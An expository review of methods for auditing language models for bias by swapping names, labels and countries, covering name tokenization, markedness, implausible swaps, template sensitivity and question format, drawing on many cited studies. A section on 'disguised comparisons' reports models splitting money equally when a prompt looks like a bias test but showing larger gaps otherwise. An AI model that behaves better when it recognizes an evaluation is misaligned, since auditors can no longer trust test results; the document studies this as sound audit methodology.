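In 2020, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord linked models' treatment of some first names to famous people with those names. In 2021, Wolfe and Caliskan found that White men's names occurred most often in training text and so were more likely to be single tokens. They also found that models represented rarer names less reliably.

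An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, asked whether the number of tokens in a name matters apart from race and gender. They put 686 names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, in which the right answer doesn't depend on the name. For each name, they recorded how often BERT, an early language model, chose wrong answers containing a particular word. When the story was about Nichelle, for example, it chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457. The rates for 736 words made up each name's profile.

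An and Rudinger then tested whether a simple rule could distinguish two groups of names by their profiles. For most pairs of groups, the rule was right almost every time, compared with about half the time for guessing. It could separate Black women's names from White women's names when all were single tokens, and names of the same race and gender that had different numbers of tokens. The results were weaker for two other early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

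Each factor therefore mattered when the other was held fixed. But the test shows only that the profiles differed, not which names fared worse. The comparisons also did not hold frequency fixed, and rare names tend to have more tokens, so some of the apparent effect of splitting could be due to rarity.

A model may also respond to a particular famous name. In the "Linda problem", a classic psychology puzzle, many people think a politically active woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, showed models the Linda problem as a worked example before asking them to solve 500 similar ones. Accuracy fell when the worked example was about Bob instead of Linda. In another test, accuracy rose when the problem itself used a generic name, such as Lauren, instead of a celebrity's, such as Taylor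 Swift. A familiar name could therefore raise or lower accuracy, at least in the models of 2024.

### Which names get a token of their own

Nayeem and Rafiei checked 497,583 first names, mainly from Florida's voter register, against the tokenizers of 12 models. Some of the models share a tokenizer, which leaves eight distinct patterns. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12.

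These counts are generous because they include a name if any of eight forms of it, with or without capitals and a preceding space, was a single token. In the form a name usually takes mid-sentence, the count falls from 13,575 to 6,769 for GPT-5's tokenizer and from 4,998 to zero for DeepSeek-V3.2's. A count of zero would mean the tokenizer splits even the most common names, so it looks more like a fault in the test than a real result.

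To compare groups, Nayeem and Rafiei used 7,469 fairly common names that mostly belong to people of one race and one gender.

| Group | Names | Single token in at least one tokenizer | Single token in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,433 | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 286 | 57.3% | 10.8% |
| Hispanic men | 637 | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Asian women | 289 | 35.6% | 6.9% |
| White women | 2,100 | 35.1% | 5.0% |
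| Black men | 648 | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic women | 1,197 | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| Black women | 879 | 12.1% | 1.4% |

Differences in the names' frequency and length do not fully explain these gaps. Nayeem and Rafiei adjusted for both with a logistic regression. They found that the odds of being a single token in at least one tokenizer were 0.42 times as high for Black names as for White names, 0.47 times as high for Hispanic names as for White names, and 3.36 times as high for men's names as for women's. An odds ratio of 0.42 means that if a White name has a 50% chance of being a single token, an otherwise similar Black name has a chance of about 30%.

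The adjusted odds for Asian names were 1.55 times those for White names, although the unadjusted shares were almost equal. This may be because the adjustment used the number of Florida voters with each name rather than how often the name appears in training text, and a name that is rare in Florida can be common in print. The same limitation affects the other ratios. If books and websites mention men more than women, men's names will appear more often in the training text than women's names that are equally common in Florida.

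### Differences inside the models

Nayeem and Rafiei next asked whether single-token names and split names lead to different processing inside a model. They made 200 pairs of names, 25 for each of the eight groups in the table. One name in each pair was a single token in the Qwen, Llama and Ministral models they tested. The other was two or three tokens in all three. They chose the pairs with the lowest values of

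|Δ log count| + 0.25 |Δ length| + 1.5 |Δ race share| + 1.5 |Δ gender share| + 0.25 (if the initials differ),

where Δ is the difference between the two names, count is the number of people with the name, and the shares measure how strongly the name is tied to one race and one gender.

The models read a description of an applicant or patient that ended "In one adjective, [name] seems". A model processes text in a series of layers, and Nayeem and Rafiei looked at the adjectives that a middle layer made likely. They scored each name as

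S(name) = Σₐ P(a | name) × w(a),

where P is the probability of adjective a and w is its weight. For a fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. Moving one percentage point of probability from "lacking" to "excellent" therefore raises the score by about 0.08. In the clinical task, words such as "worried" have positive weights, so a higher score means more concern about the patient.

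They used half of the pairs to choose the adjectives and the layer, and the other half to measure the gaps. A positive number in the table means the single-token name scored higher.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3B | Average | Average at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Hiring | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.072 | −0.100 |
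| Clinical concern | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Lending | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.051 | 0.081 |

All four averages in the middle layers have 95% confidence intervals above zero, but Qwen accounts for more than 90% of each. Its fellowship gap is equivalent to moving about 4.5 percentage points of probability from "lacking" to "excellent", compared with 0.3 points for Llama. In a broader test of eight models, 20 of the 32 combinations of model and task had a clearly positive gap.

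The last column matters most for a swap audit, because auditors normally see only the output. There, the fellowship gap was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the hiring and clinical gaps had reversed. An auditor who read only the models' adjectives for job applicants would find that split names did slightly better.

In a separate experiment, Nayeem and Rafiei altered the models' internal representations of two names, moving one toward favorable adjectives and the other away from them. The models' later choice between the two people shifted in the expected direction in at least 195 of 200 pairs. This shows that the models can use these associations when they choose, but not that splitting a name into tokens changes the choice, because the researchers altered the representations directly.

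Nayeem and Rafiei conclude only that how a tokenizer handles a name helps predict the model's internal response among names similar on the other features they measured. They don't claim that tokenization alone causes any of these differences. They could not observe how often each name appeared in the training text, so the single-token names may also have been more frequent.

### What models know about countries and companies

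Models trained further on Polish text give clearer evidence that training text changes what a model recognizes. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested 12 models on 1,200 real athletes, writers, musicians and cities. Brzezinka estimated how familiar each one was to a model from the model's internal state just before it answered, then compared these estimates with page views on Polish Wikipedia. Two of the models were versions of Llama and Mistral models with further training on Polish text, which raised the correlation with page views from 0.19 to 0.36 in one and from 0.10 to 0.28 in the other. The tokenizers stayed the same, so they cannot explain the change.

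The Polish model Bielik-11B correctly answered 6% of questions about the least-viewed tenth of these people and cities, and 68% of questions about the most-viewed tenth.

Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge drawn from Wikipedia, found that models did worst on African and Asian content and attributed this to limited training data. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) offers the same explanation for two earlier findings, that models made more errors about poorer countries and that they recalled events in the United States better than events in France or Brazil. It also cites an audit in which South American sources made up less than 0.2% of training datasets on average. Yet South America was among the regions where models did best in *ListQA*. Text about a region can come from sources elsewhere, and the questions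 may not have been equally hard for every region, so these results don't establish how much the volume of text matters.

*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) found the opposite pattern. Four models answered 35,880 questions about national statistics on AI, such as the number of patents or laws. An answer counted as accurate if it was within 10% of the true figure. The models were accurate 35.1% of the time for African countries and 24.4% for European ones.

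Hung doubts that the models have more information about Africa and suggests two other explanations. One is that the 10% rule favors small numbers. Hung's example does not support this, because it compares an estimate that is 9% too low with one that is 20% too low. A more likely problem is that some small numbers are easy to guess. A model that answers that a country passed no AI laws in 2023 may well be right without having any information about that country. Hung's other explanation is that the hardest statistics, such as computing power, exist almost only for rich countries. This probably explains some of the gap, but the advantage for Africa remained after Hung adjusted for the broad subject of the question.

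For companies, the pattern depends on whether the auditor counts correct or wrong answers. Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, asked models more than 197,000 questions about the annual revenue of 17,621 companies on American stock exchanges. For a company with ten times the market value, GPT-4o's odds of giving a figure within 10% of the truth were about 2.5 times as high, and its odds of giving a wrong figure were about 10% higher. These odds could both rise because the model was more likely to give a figure at all for a larger company.

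Whether a model refuses to answer when it lacks knowledge also depends on the model and the prompt. Hung's models declined to answer less than 0.1% of the time, even though 71.8% of their answers were wrong figures. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) told 36 models to reply "unknown" if they did not recognize a name. Only about one model in eight recognized a typical gold medalist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models usually replied "unknown". The recognition rate for open-source software projects was 87%. An auditor therefore can't assume that models will recognize a person who is prestigious.

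Auditors therefore need to record correct answers, wrong answers, hedges and refusals separately. In Hung's data, counting only refusals would show almost no difference between countries, while counting only wrong figures would make GPT-4o appear to serve large companies worse.

### Confounder or mechanism

Suppose a hiring model gives an average rating of 3.6 to applicants with single-token names and 3.4 to applicants with names split into several tokens, whatever their race. Suppose also that 90% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants have single-token names.

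| | White applicants | Black applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token names | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0 |
| Split names | 3.40 | 3.40 | 0 |
| All applicants | 3.58 | 3.52 | 0.06 |

If the auditor claims that the model has a negative attitude toward Black people, tokenization is a confounder, because it differs between the two sets of names and changes the ratings for a reason unrelated to that attitude. Comparing names with the same number of tokens removes the gap in ratings, which is the right result for this claim.

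If the claim is that the hiring tool gives Black applicants lower ratings, tokenization is one mechanism behind those ratings, and adjusting for it would hide the 0.06 points that Black applicants lose. An and Rudinger similarly write that tracing unequal treatment to tokenization would not resolve the fairness concern, though it might suggest technical solutions. For example, a developer could add training text that contains the rarer names.

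The same distinction applies to countries. A model may give an aid worker a detailed plan for Kenya and a vague one for Chad because its training data contained less about Chad. That difference is good evidence that the model is less useful to people working in Chad, though it does little to show hostility toward the country.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to match names on frequency and number of tokens. Auditors have to redo the matching for each tokenizer, since BERT's keeps "Nancy" whole while GPT-2's can split it into "N" and "ancy". When Nayeem and Rafiei extended their test to eight models, only 47 of their 100 evaluation pairs still contrasted a single-token name with a multi-token one in every model.

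Matching can also leave very few names to compare. In one sample, about 214 White men's names were single tokens in all 12 tokenizers, compared with about 12 Black women's names. Results for those 12 names may not apply to the other 867 Black women's names, and the matched names may still differ in what else they suggest, such as class or age.

Using many names per group reduces the effect of any one unusual name, such as a celebrity's. But if one group's names are rarer on average, adding more names makes the estimate of the combined effect of group and rarity more precise without separating the two.

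Invented entities can show how a model responds to something it has never encountered. Brzezinka made up 240 Polish names and places, checked that none existed, and chose ones with token counts similar to those of the real ones. Li and Shi included fictional people in their test and found recognition rates of at most 2%, which confirmed that higher scores reflected real knowledge. The rate was 6% for fictional papers, because a descriptive title lets a model guess what the paper says.

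Adding an invented company to a swap audit could help show whether a model is reacting to a particular small company or to unfamiliarity. If the model rates the small company and the invented one equally far below a famous competitor, unfamiliarity may be enough to explain the gap. However, fragments of an invented name can carry associations, and a model may treat the company's existence as doubtful. Real but obscure entities, like the rare surnames in the Chilean study, avoid the problem of doubtful existence.

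Regression adjustment keeps all the names and estimates the factors together, for example with

rating = β₀ + β₁ × group + β₂ × log frequency + β₃ × number of tokens + error.

Here β₁ is the difference between groups for names of the same frequency and length in tokens. The estimate depends on how accurately frequency is measured. If an auditor uses voter records because the training text is secret, the estimate can include differences in how often the names appeared in that text that the records don't capture. The estimate also depends on the assumed equation when the groups barely overlap, for example if nearly all of one group's names are single tokens and nearly all of the other's are split.

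Reporting the adjusted gap beside the unadjusted one shows how much of the difference frequency and tokenization might explain.

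## Unnatural and implausible prompts

A swap can make one version of a prompt less natural than the other, even when every word in both is common. American journalists often described Barack Obama as a Black president, but they rarely describe Joe Biden as a White president. Linguists use the term markedness for this habit of naming some groups but not the presumed default. A woman who runs a company may likewise be called a "female CEO", while a man is just called a "CEO". An auditor who compares "a Black president" with "a White president" therefore compares a familiar phrase with an odd one, and a model trained on ordinary text may respond to the oddness.

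### Text that labels people as White

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, found signs of such a response in sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, neutral or negative. They put labels for six racial groups into three sets of templates:

- The Amazon set has equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative sentences, such as "It was a splendid show of White heritage."
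- NS-Prompts has job descriptions based on Wikipedia, such as a definition of a cartoonist that becomes a definition of "a White cartoonist". All of them are neutral.
- Regard has short statements about a person of the given race, for example that the person was a pimp.

They first trained models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families to classify sentiment, then counted two kinds of error. A model could call a positive or neutral sentence negative, or it could call a negative or neutral sentence positive. For each kind of error,

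gap for a group = error rate for that group − average error rate across the six groups.

If a model wrongly called 14% of sentences about White people negative and the average was 10%, the gap would be 4 percentage points.

On the Amazon templates, most models wrongly labeled sentences about White people as negative significantly more often than average, and all of them wrongly labeled such sentences as positive less often than average. With the job descriptions, only the RoBERTa and Llama-2 models produced too many negative labels for White people, but every model produced too few positive ones. Sentences about African Americans often showed similar gaps.

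Kohankhaki and colleagues also prompted six models to classify the Amazon sentences without the extra training. The same pattern appeared in most settings, though with more uncertainty, so the training does not seem to be the cause.

The researchers suspect that the gaps come from a mismatch between the templates, which always state the group, and the training text, which seldom says that someone is White. They don't believe the models are biased against White people. They tested two other default groups, heterosexual people and men, and found similar gaps. *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, their 2024 preprint of the same study, adds that GPT-3 also produced less positive text about people labeled White than about other racial groups.

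This evidence fits markedness but does not establish it. The preprint called errors about default groups "unlikely to be natural biases". The final version is more cautious and says a proper test would require training a model from scratch on text that labels every group consistently. The team has not done this, and it would be expensive.

At least two other explanations are possible. One is that the label changes what a sentence means. Many Americans would associate "a splendid show of White heritage" with white nationalism, so a model that doesn't classify it as positive may be correct. This explanation is related to markedness, because writers who usually omit "White" tend to include it when race is the subject. But a change in meaning can't easily explain the results for job descriptions.

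The other possibility is a quirk of the word "White", which is also a color. Judging by the number of sentences per group, Kohankhaki and colleagues probably used one label for White people, two for African Americans and three for American Indians. If so, any quirk of "White" would affect every sentence about that group.

The size of the problem also varies by model. The rate of wrongly calling a sentence negative differed between the highest and lowest groups by an average of 20.7 percentage points in Llama-2-13B and 2.0 points in the newer Llama-3-8B.

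### Adding a version without a label

Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest testing "a CEO" as well as "a White CEO". The extra version would matter if, for example, a model wrongly classifies some neutral job descriptions as positive.

| Wording | Share called positive |
|---|---|
| A cartoonist | 20% |
| A Black cartoonist | 15% |
| A White cartoonist | 12% |

The usual swap shows a 3-point gap against White cartoonists. But suppose the model assumes that "a cartoonist" is White, and that most real text about White cartoonists doesn't mention their race. Then White cartoonists will usually get a rate close to 20%, and Black cartoonists whose race the text mentions will get 15%, so in practice the gap would be about 5 points against Black cartoonists.

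Text without a label is difficult to interpret because it refers to a mixture of people. An auditor also has to know which group the model treats as the default, which may differ by occupation. For example, "a nurse" probably suggests a woman.

Kohankhaki and colleagues would rather use text whose authors or subjects belong to a known group than insert labels. They report that two earlier studies of this kind did not find the strange pattern. But one of them was about chest X-rays, so it is weak evidence of how a language model responds to the word "White".

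Replacing labels with names avoids part of the problem, because stating a name is normal, but it also brings in class, age and the other associations described earlier.

### Swaps that make a prompt false

Some swaps produce a prompt that is wrong, not just unusual. Suppose an auditor takes the medical record of a man with an enlarged prostate and changes "man" to "woman". A model might treat this as a clerical error, or it might infer that the patient is a transgender woman. In either case, the two prompts differ in more than gender, so a difference in the model's advice is hard to interpret.

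Leaving out conditions that affect only one sex removes the most obviously implausible prompts. It doesn't help when a record is plausible for both sexes but the right answer differs. Severe pain in the lower abdomen of a 25-year-old woman could come from an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can kill her, so a model may be correct to rate her case as more urgent than that of a man with the same record. Deciding which records to keep takes clinical knowledge, and the results then apply only to those records.

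Historical disputes cause a similar problem for country swaps. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) collected 109 events, each involving two countries from among the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, they gave a model a neutral description and two statements, one from each country's point of view. The model could choose either statement, rate both as equally correct, or rate both as incorrect or misleading.

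The first version of the prompt gave the statements no country labels. The second labeled each view with the country that held it. The third, called "Substituted Participants", swapped the labels, so the American view appeared as China's and the Chinese view as America's. The researchers wanted to know whether the models were responding to the country's name or to the content of the statement.

| Model | "Both incorrect": no labels | "Both incorrect": correct labels | "Both incorrect": exchanged labels |
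|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 7.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.5% | 0.0% | 66.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 4.8% | 26.2% | 76.2% |
| GigaChat-Max | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% |

These figures are for disputes between the United States and China. Each is based on only 42 answers (14 events at three temperature settings), but the increase is large in three of the four models.

Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the exchanged names may have confused the models, but the models may also have been right. If a prompt presents Washington's case for sanctions against China as Beijing's view, "incorrect or misleading" is a fair answer because the prompt misstates Beijing's view. The test results don't show whether a model preferred a country or recognized that the prompt was false. Reading the reasons the models had to give for each choice might help distinguish the two.

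Invented events avoid false history, but they can still be implausible. In *Poli-Bias*, models sometimes rejected an imaginary event in only one of its two versions. Auditors can reduce the problem by having people rate how believable each version is and keeping pairs with similar ratings. They should also report rejected premises separately, as they would refusals.

### How much the template matters

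Even when both versions are plausible, the result may depend on the sentence around the swap. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates Is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) edited templates from earlier studies by hand while preserving their meaning, and concluded that the resulting bias scores were unreliable. Selvam and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2023 with the way researchers construct bias benchmarks. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, but an auditor who writes only one template still can't tell how much of the result is due to its wording. *Compared to What?* goes further by measuring a paraphrase baseline for the swap itself.

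Simple templates can also miss gaps that appear in more realistic prompts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding realistic details to hiring prompts revealed differences between groups that simpler prompts had not shown. A model that treats applicants equally in a two-sentence prompt may therefore treat them unequally in a company's actual screening system.

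However, extra detail doesn't always widen a gap, as GPT-4's bicycle offers showed. In that case, the details supplied missing facts. Details can also change how strict the decision is and what kind of employer the model infers, and they may make the prompt look less like a test. An auditor has to add details one at a time to find out which ones matter.

There is no general rule for predicting results on one kind of prompt from results on another. *Position: Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* criticizes the field for lacking a formal framework for predicting when test results will generalize to real users. Without one, the best available way to assess a particular product is to test the prompt it uses.

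### The case for templates

A major advantage of templates is that the auditor controls what the text says. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) used this control to write sentences that determine the correct answer whatever entity appears in them. In one, country X publishes an ambitious plan but cannot support its funding claims when its partners ask for proof. The correct label is "not credible", whether X is Sweden or Algeria.

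GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 template sentences for each of 12 tasks. Elbouanani and colleagues filled them with the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies. Using 16 open models, three languages and four prompt formats, they produced about 1.9 billion data points.

They gave each label k a weight w(k), with higher weights for more favorable labels, and calculated a score for entity e in sentence j:

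s(e, j) = Σₖ w(k) × P(k | e, j).

They then compared each entity with all the others in the same sentence:

δ(e, j) = [s(e, j) − mean of s in sentence j] ÷ standard deviation of s in sentence j.

When these scores are averaged over sentences and tasks, Sweden ranks highest among countries, at 0.62, and North Korea lowest, at −1.26. Left-wing politicians scored higher than right-wing ones, and Western companies scored higher than companies from the Global South.

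To check whether artificial sentences give realistic results, the researchers repeated the procedure with news articles, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked claims. They scored each entity on the natural text and on matching synthetic text, then correlated the two sets of scores. Across seven models, three languages and five comparisons, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.98, and 87 of the 105 were at least 0.80.

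This is good evidence that the ranking of politicians, parties and companies doesn't depend much on who wrote the sentences. It answers the worry that a template audit measures only the peculiarities of its templates, but it is less informative about other questions.

None of the natural datasets was about countries, so the validation doesn't cover the study's results for Sweden or North Korea. Elbouanani and colleagues also edited the natural text, replacing each entity with a placeholder and having GPT-5.1 rewrite sentences that contained revealing details, such as a person's gender or specific policies. GPT-5.1 also wrote the synthetic sentences, which may have made the two sets more alike.

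As with the exchange rates between lives, a high correlation doesn't show that the effects are equally large. Dividing by the standard deviation adds to this problem, because some countries could be a full standard deviation below the mean even if swapping countries changed the raw scores by only a hundredth of a point.

Both kinds of text also used the same classification format, so the comparison can't show how a model would write an essay about a politician or handle a 50-page report. Elbouanani and colleagues don't claim it does.

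Some sentences leave more room for judgment than the one about the funding claims. In one, a company faces "noticeable delays and irregularities" that worry the people it deals with, and the model must choose among four levels of financial risk. More than one level seems defensible, and a model might reasonably use what it knows about the company to choose. Even with the best prompt format, the models' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.78 for countries and 0.65 for companies. Either weak models or ambiguous sentences could explain these scores.

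Accuracy results help show which biases have practical consequences. On the credibility task, the F1 score for North Korea was 0.16 below average, which suggests that the name led models to ignore evidence in the text. But replacing every entity with "X" did not significantly change overall performance, so the names seem to have reduced accuracy a lot for a few entities and very little for most.

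### Replaying real messages under different names

Auditors can use messages that people have actually sent instead of inventing prompts. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. ChatGPT can remember a user's name from earlier chats, and at the time it had a name in about 15% of conversations. The researchers took the first message of a conversation and generated new answers to it, changing only the stored name.

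In one message from a public dataset, a user asked for five simple projects for "ece". ChatGPT suggested electrical and computer engineering projects 95% of the time for a user named Anthony and 52% of the time for a user named Ashley. Most of the other answers suggested projects for early childhood education.

Because answers vary at random, a single pair proves little. Eloundou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o look at pairs of answers without knowing which user had received which, and judge whether one way of assigning them would reflect a harmful stereotype. Their measure was

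net rate = P(pair fits the stereotype) − P(pair fits the reverse).

For the "ece" message, suppose the grader counts every pair with one education answer and one engineering answer. The stereotype appears in 0.48 × 0.95 = 45.6% of pairs and its reverse in 0.52 × 0.05 = 2.6%. The net rate is the first minus the second, or 43%. It would be zero if both names got education half the time.

Most messages produced a much smaller gap. For random English prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in the six models tested, which ran from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. Rates were highest for story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. A separate check of 100,000 chats with GPT-4o-mini found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race.

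The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but at only 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White users and 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White users.

Results are still sensitive to wording when the prompts are real messages. In a longer version of the paper from 2024, Eloundou and colleagues report that changing "5" to "some" in the "ece" message eliminated the gap between Anthony and Ashley. But real messages give the auditor a sensible set of wordings to average over, because they are sampled from actual use.

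With this method, an auditor can replay only the first message of a conversation, because a different answer might have changed what the user wrote next. The researchers had to remove the small fraction of messages that mentioned the user's name or revealed gender or race, since a new name could have contradicted them. Outsiders can't repeat the main analysis without OpenAI's private data, though they can use the public conversations.

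The findings also concern people who use a chatbot, not people whom a model evaluates. To support the distinction, Eloundou and colleagues mixed 18,900 ordinary chat messages with the same number of prompts from Tamkin and colleagues' decision scenarios. A standard clustering program separated the two types almost perfectly. That isn't surprising, since the decision prompts came from only 70 scenarios and repeated much of their wording. The result also doesn't show that the models' biases differ between the two settings. An auditor of a hiring tool would still need real applications, such as the teachers' files that Gaebler and colleagues used.

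People from different groups ask about different subjects and write in different styles. Swapping names in a fixed message also can't detect bias that arises from these differences, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. If ChatGPT gave worse answers to questions in African American Vernacular English, replaying such a question under the names Emily and Lakisha would produce equally poor answers, and the audit would find no gap.

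## Question format and models that recognize the test

After choosing the names and the template, an auditor has to decide whether the model should score each applicant separately, answer yes or no, or rank several applicants. Audits that used different formats have disagreed about which groups models favor, and the format may be part of the reason.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested this with requests for charity. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, then added names that signal one of four racial groups and one of two genders. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked groups of two to five appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among the appeals in a group.

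| Compared with White claimants | Rated alone (points) | Ranked together (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and a negative number means lower priority. Lukk concludes that the format changes the direction of bias, but only Asian claimants went from a clear advantage to a clear disadvantage. Black claimants lost their advantage without falling behind, and the interval for Hispanic claimants' rankings includes zero. The effects are also small, since 0.067 positions amounts to losing about one place in every 15 rankings.

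The models always rated appeals one at a time and always ranked them in groups, so the results can't show whether the change came from seeing several claimants together or from having to rank them.

### Obvious and disguised comparisons

Lukk presented the groups of appeals in two ways. In a transparent group, the appeals differed only in the names. In a disguised group, each claimant also had a different story, so no single prompt looked like a bias test.

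When the names in a transparent group signaled different races, the median model divided the money equally every time, compared with 2% of the time in the disguised groups. The average gap between White claimants and the other racial groups was $36 in transparent groups and $121 in disguised ones. For gender, the gaps were $25 and $102.

These averages ignore the direction of each model's gap, so random variation pushes them above zero. Equal splitting removes that variation, but in disguised groups the amounts vary because the stories differ. Some of the increase from $36 to $121 could therefore appear even if the names had no effect. To find out how much, an auditor needs disguised groups whose names don't signal different races.

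The gaps are also small compared with the effect of the claimants' stories. Claimants whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those whose own choices caused it.

### The same names in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran took Lukk's 40 pairs of first and last names and put them on job applications, credit files and emergency cases. They used 12 base profiles in each domain and five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated each profile, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles in groups of four, with ties allowed. There were four kinds of group:

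- **Transparent.** One profile appeared under four names, one for each race.
- **Irrelevant detail.** One profile appeared under four names of the same race and gender, with only a hobby or neighborhood changed.
- **Disguised.** Four profiles of different quality appeared under names of four races.
- **Placebo.** Four profiles of different quality appeared under names of the same race and gender, which the researchers sorted into made-up groups.

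The placebo groups are made-up groups that serve as negative controls. Any gap between them shows how large a difference the design can produce without a difference in race.

To measure the effect of race in disguised groups, the researchers balanced the names across prompts with an arrangement called a Graeco-Latin square. This is one example, with each applicant's place in the prompt in brackets:

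| Prompt | Strongest profile | Second | Third | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White (1st) | Black (2nd) | Hispanic (3rd) | Asian (4th) |
| 2 | Black (3rd) | White (4th) | Asian (1st) | Hispanic (2nd) |
| 3 | Hispanic (4th) | Asian (3rd) | White (2nd) | Black (1st) |
| 4 | Asian (2nd) | Hispanic (1st) | Black (4th) | White (3rd) |

In prompt 1, the White applicant has the strongest profile, so a model that ranks that applicant first may be responding only to the quality of the profile. Over the four prompts, each race is assigned each level of quality once and each place in the list once, so the effects of quality and position cancel out when the ranks are averaged.

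The study used 40,726 requests. Its 36 planned comparisons covered three domains, four groups and three formats, and none was significant after correction. The main test measured whether Black job applicants did better relative to White applicants when models rated them than when models ranked them. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

That result alone is weak evidence against Lukk, because its wide interval includes a reversal as large as the one Lukk reported. The test also concerned Black applicants, whereas the clear change of direction in Lukk's data was for Asian claimants. For Asian job applicants, the corresponding difference was −0.02, with an even wider interval of −0.29 to 0.24.

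### How much the null results rule out

An audit may find no disparity because it is unable to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this with a positive control, a known effect that the audit should find. They planted disparities of four sizes in the triage rankings and tried to recover them.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
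| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The method reliably found the two larger disparities, but the intervals for the two smaller ones, which are closer to the sizes in dispute, include zero.

The equivalence tests are more informative. Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins equal to Lukk's results, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings, and tested whether they could rule out effects that large.

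For ratings, they could in all three domains. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White ones, and the test ruled out an advantage larger than 0.084 points. A small advantage for Black names in ratings remains plausible, because the intervals for hiring (0.002 to 0.092) and lending (0.016 to 0.074), each taken alone, exclude zero. When the researchers let two of the models reason before answering, the hiring advantage for those models fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

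For rankings, the researchers could rule out such an effect only in hiring, and only after collecting 3,000 more rankings. The original sample ruled out penalties larger than 0.174 positions, and the larger sample lowered that limit to 0.052. They disclose that they collected the extra data after seeing the first estimate. In lending and triage, the smallest effects the study could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty as large as Lukk's could have gone undetected.

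Even the hiring result has a gap, because the bound of 0.052 comes from comparing Black and White applicants, while the margin of 0.067 comes from Lukk's result for Asian claimants. The study therefore rules out a penalty of that size for a group that Lukk had not found penalized in rankings.

### Why the two studies may differ

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions lower than White ones, and Black claimants' ratings were 0.193 points higher. Both effects are in the same direction as Lukk's, but both intervals include zero.

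The match in direction suggests that something about the charity appeals produces the pattern. But the studies also differ in that Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, while Lukk asked for a ranking. Forcing models to rank similar claimants may have helped create the penalties.

The two studies also had no models in common, and that alone could explain a difference this small. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. One model showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later, although the provider still offered it under the same identifier.

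Lukk's results are good evidence that an audit of charity appeals can produce different results for the same models when the question format changes. Those results and the follow-up together don't support a general rule that ratings favor minority applicants and rankings penalize them. An auditor who uses ratings to test a model for a product that ranks people should repeat the test with rankings.

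### The advantage of being listed first

Models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study ranked the applicant listed first in the prompt 0.11 positions higher than the others (interval 0.03 to 0.18). This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender on rankings. The interval for their difference includes zero, so being listed first mattered about as much as the names, and possibly more.

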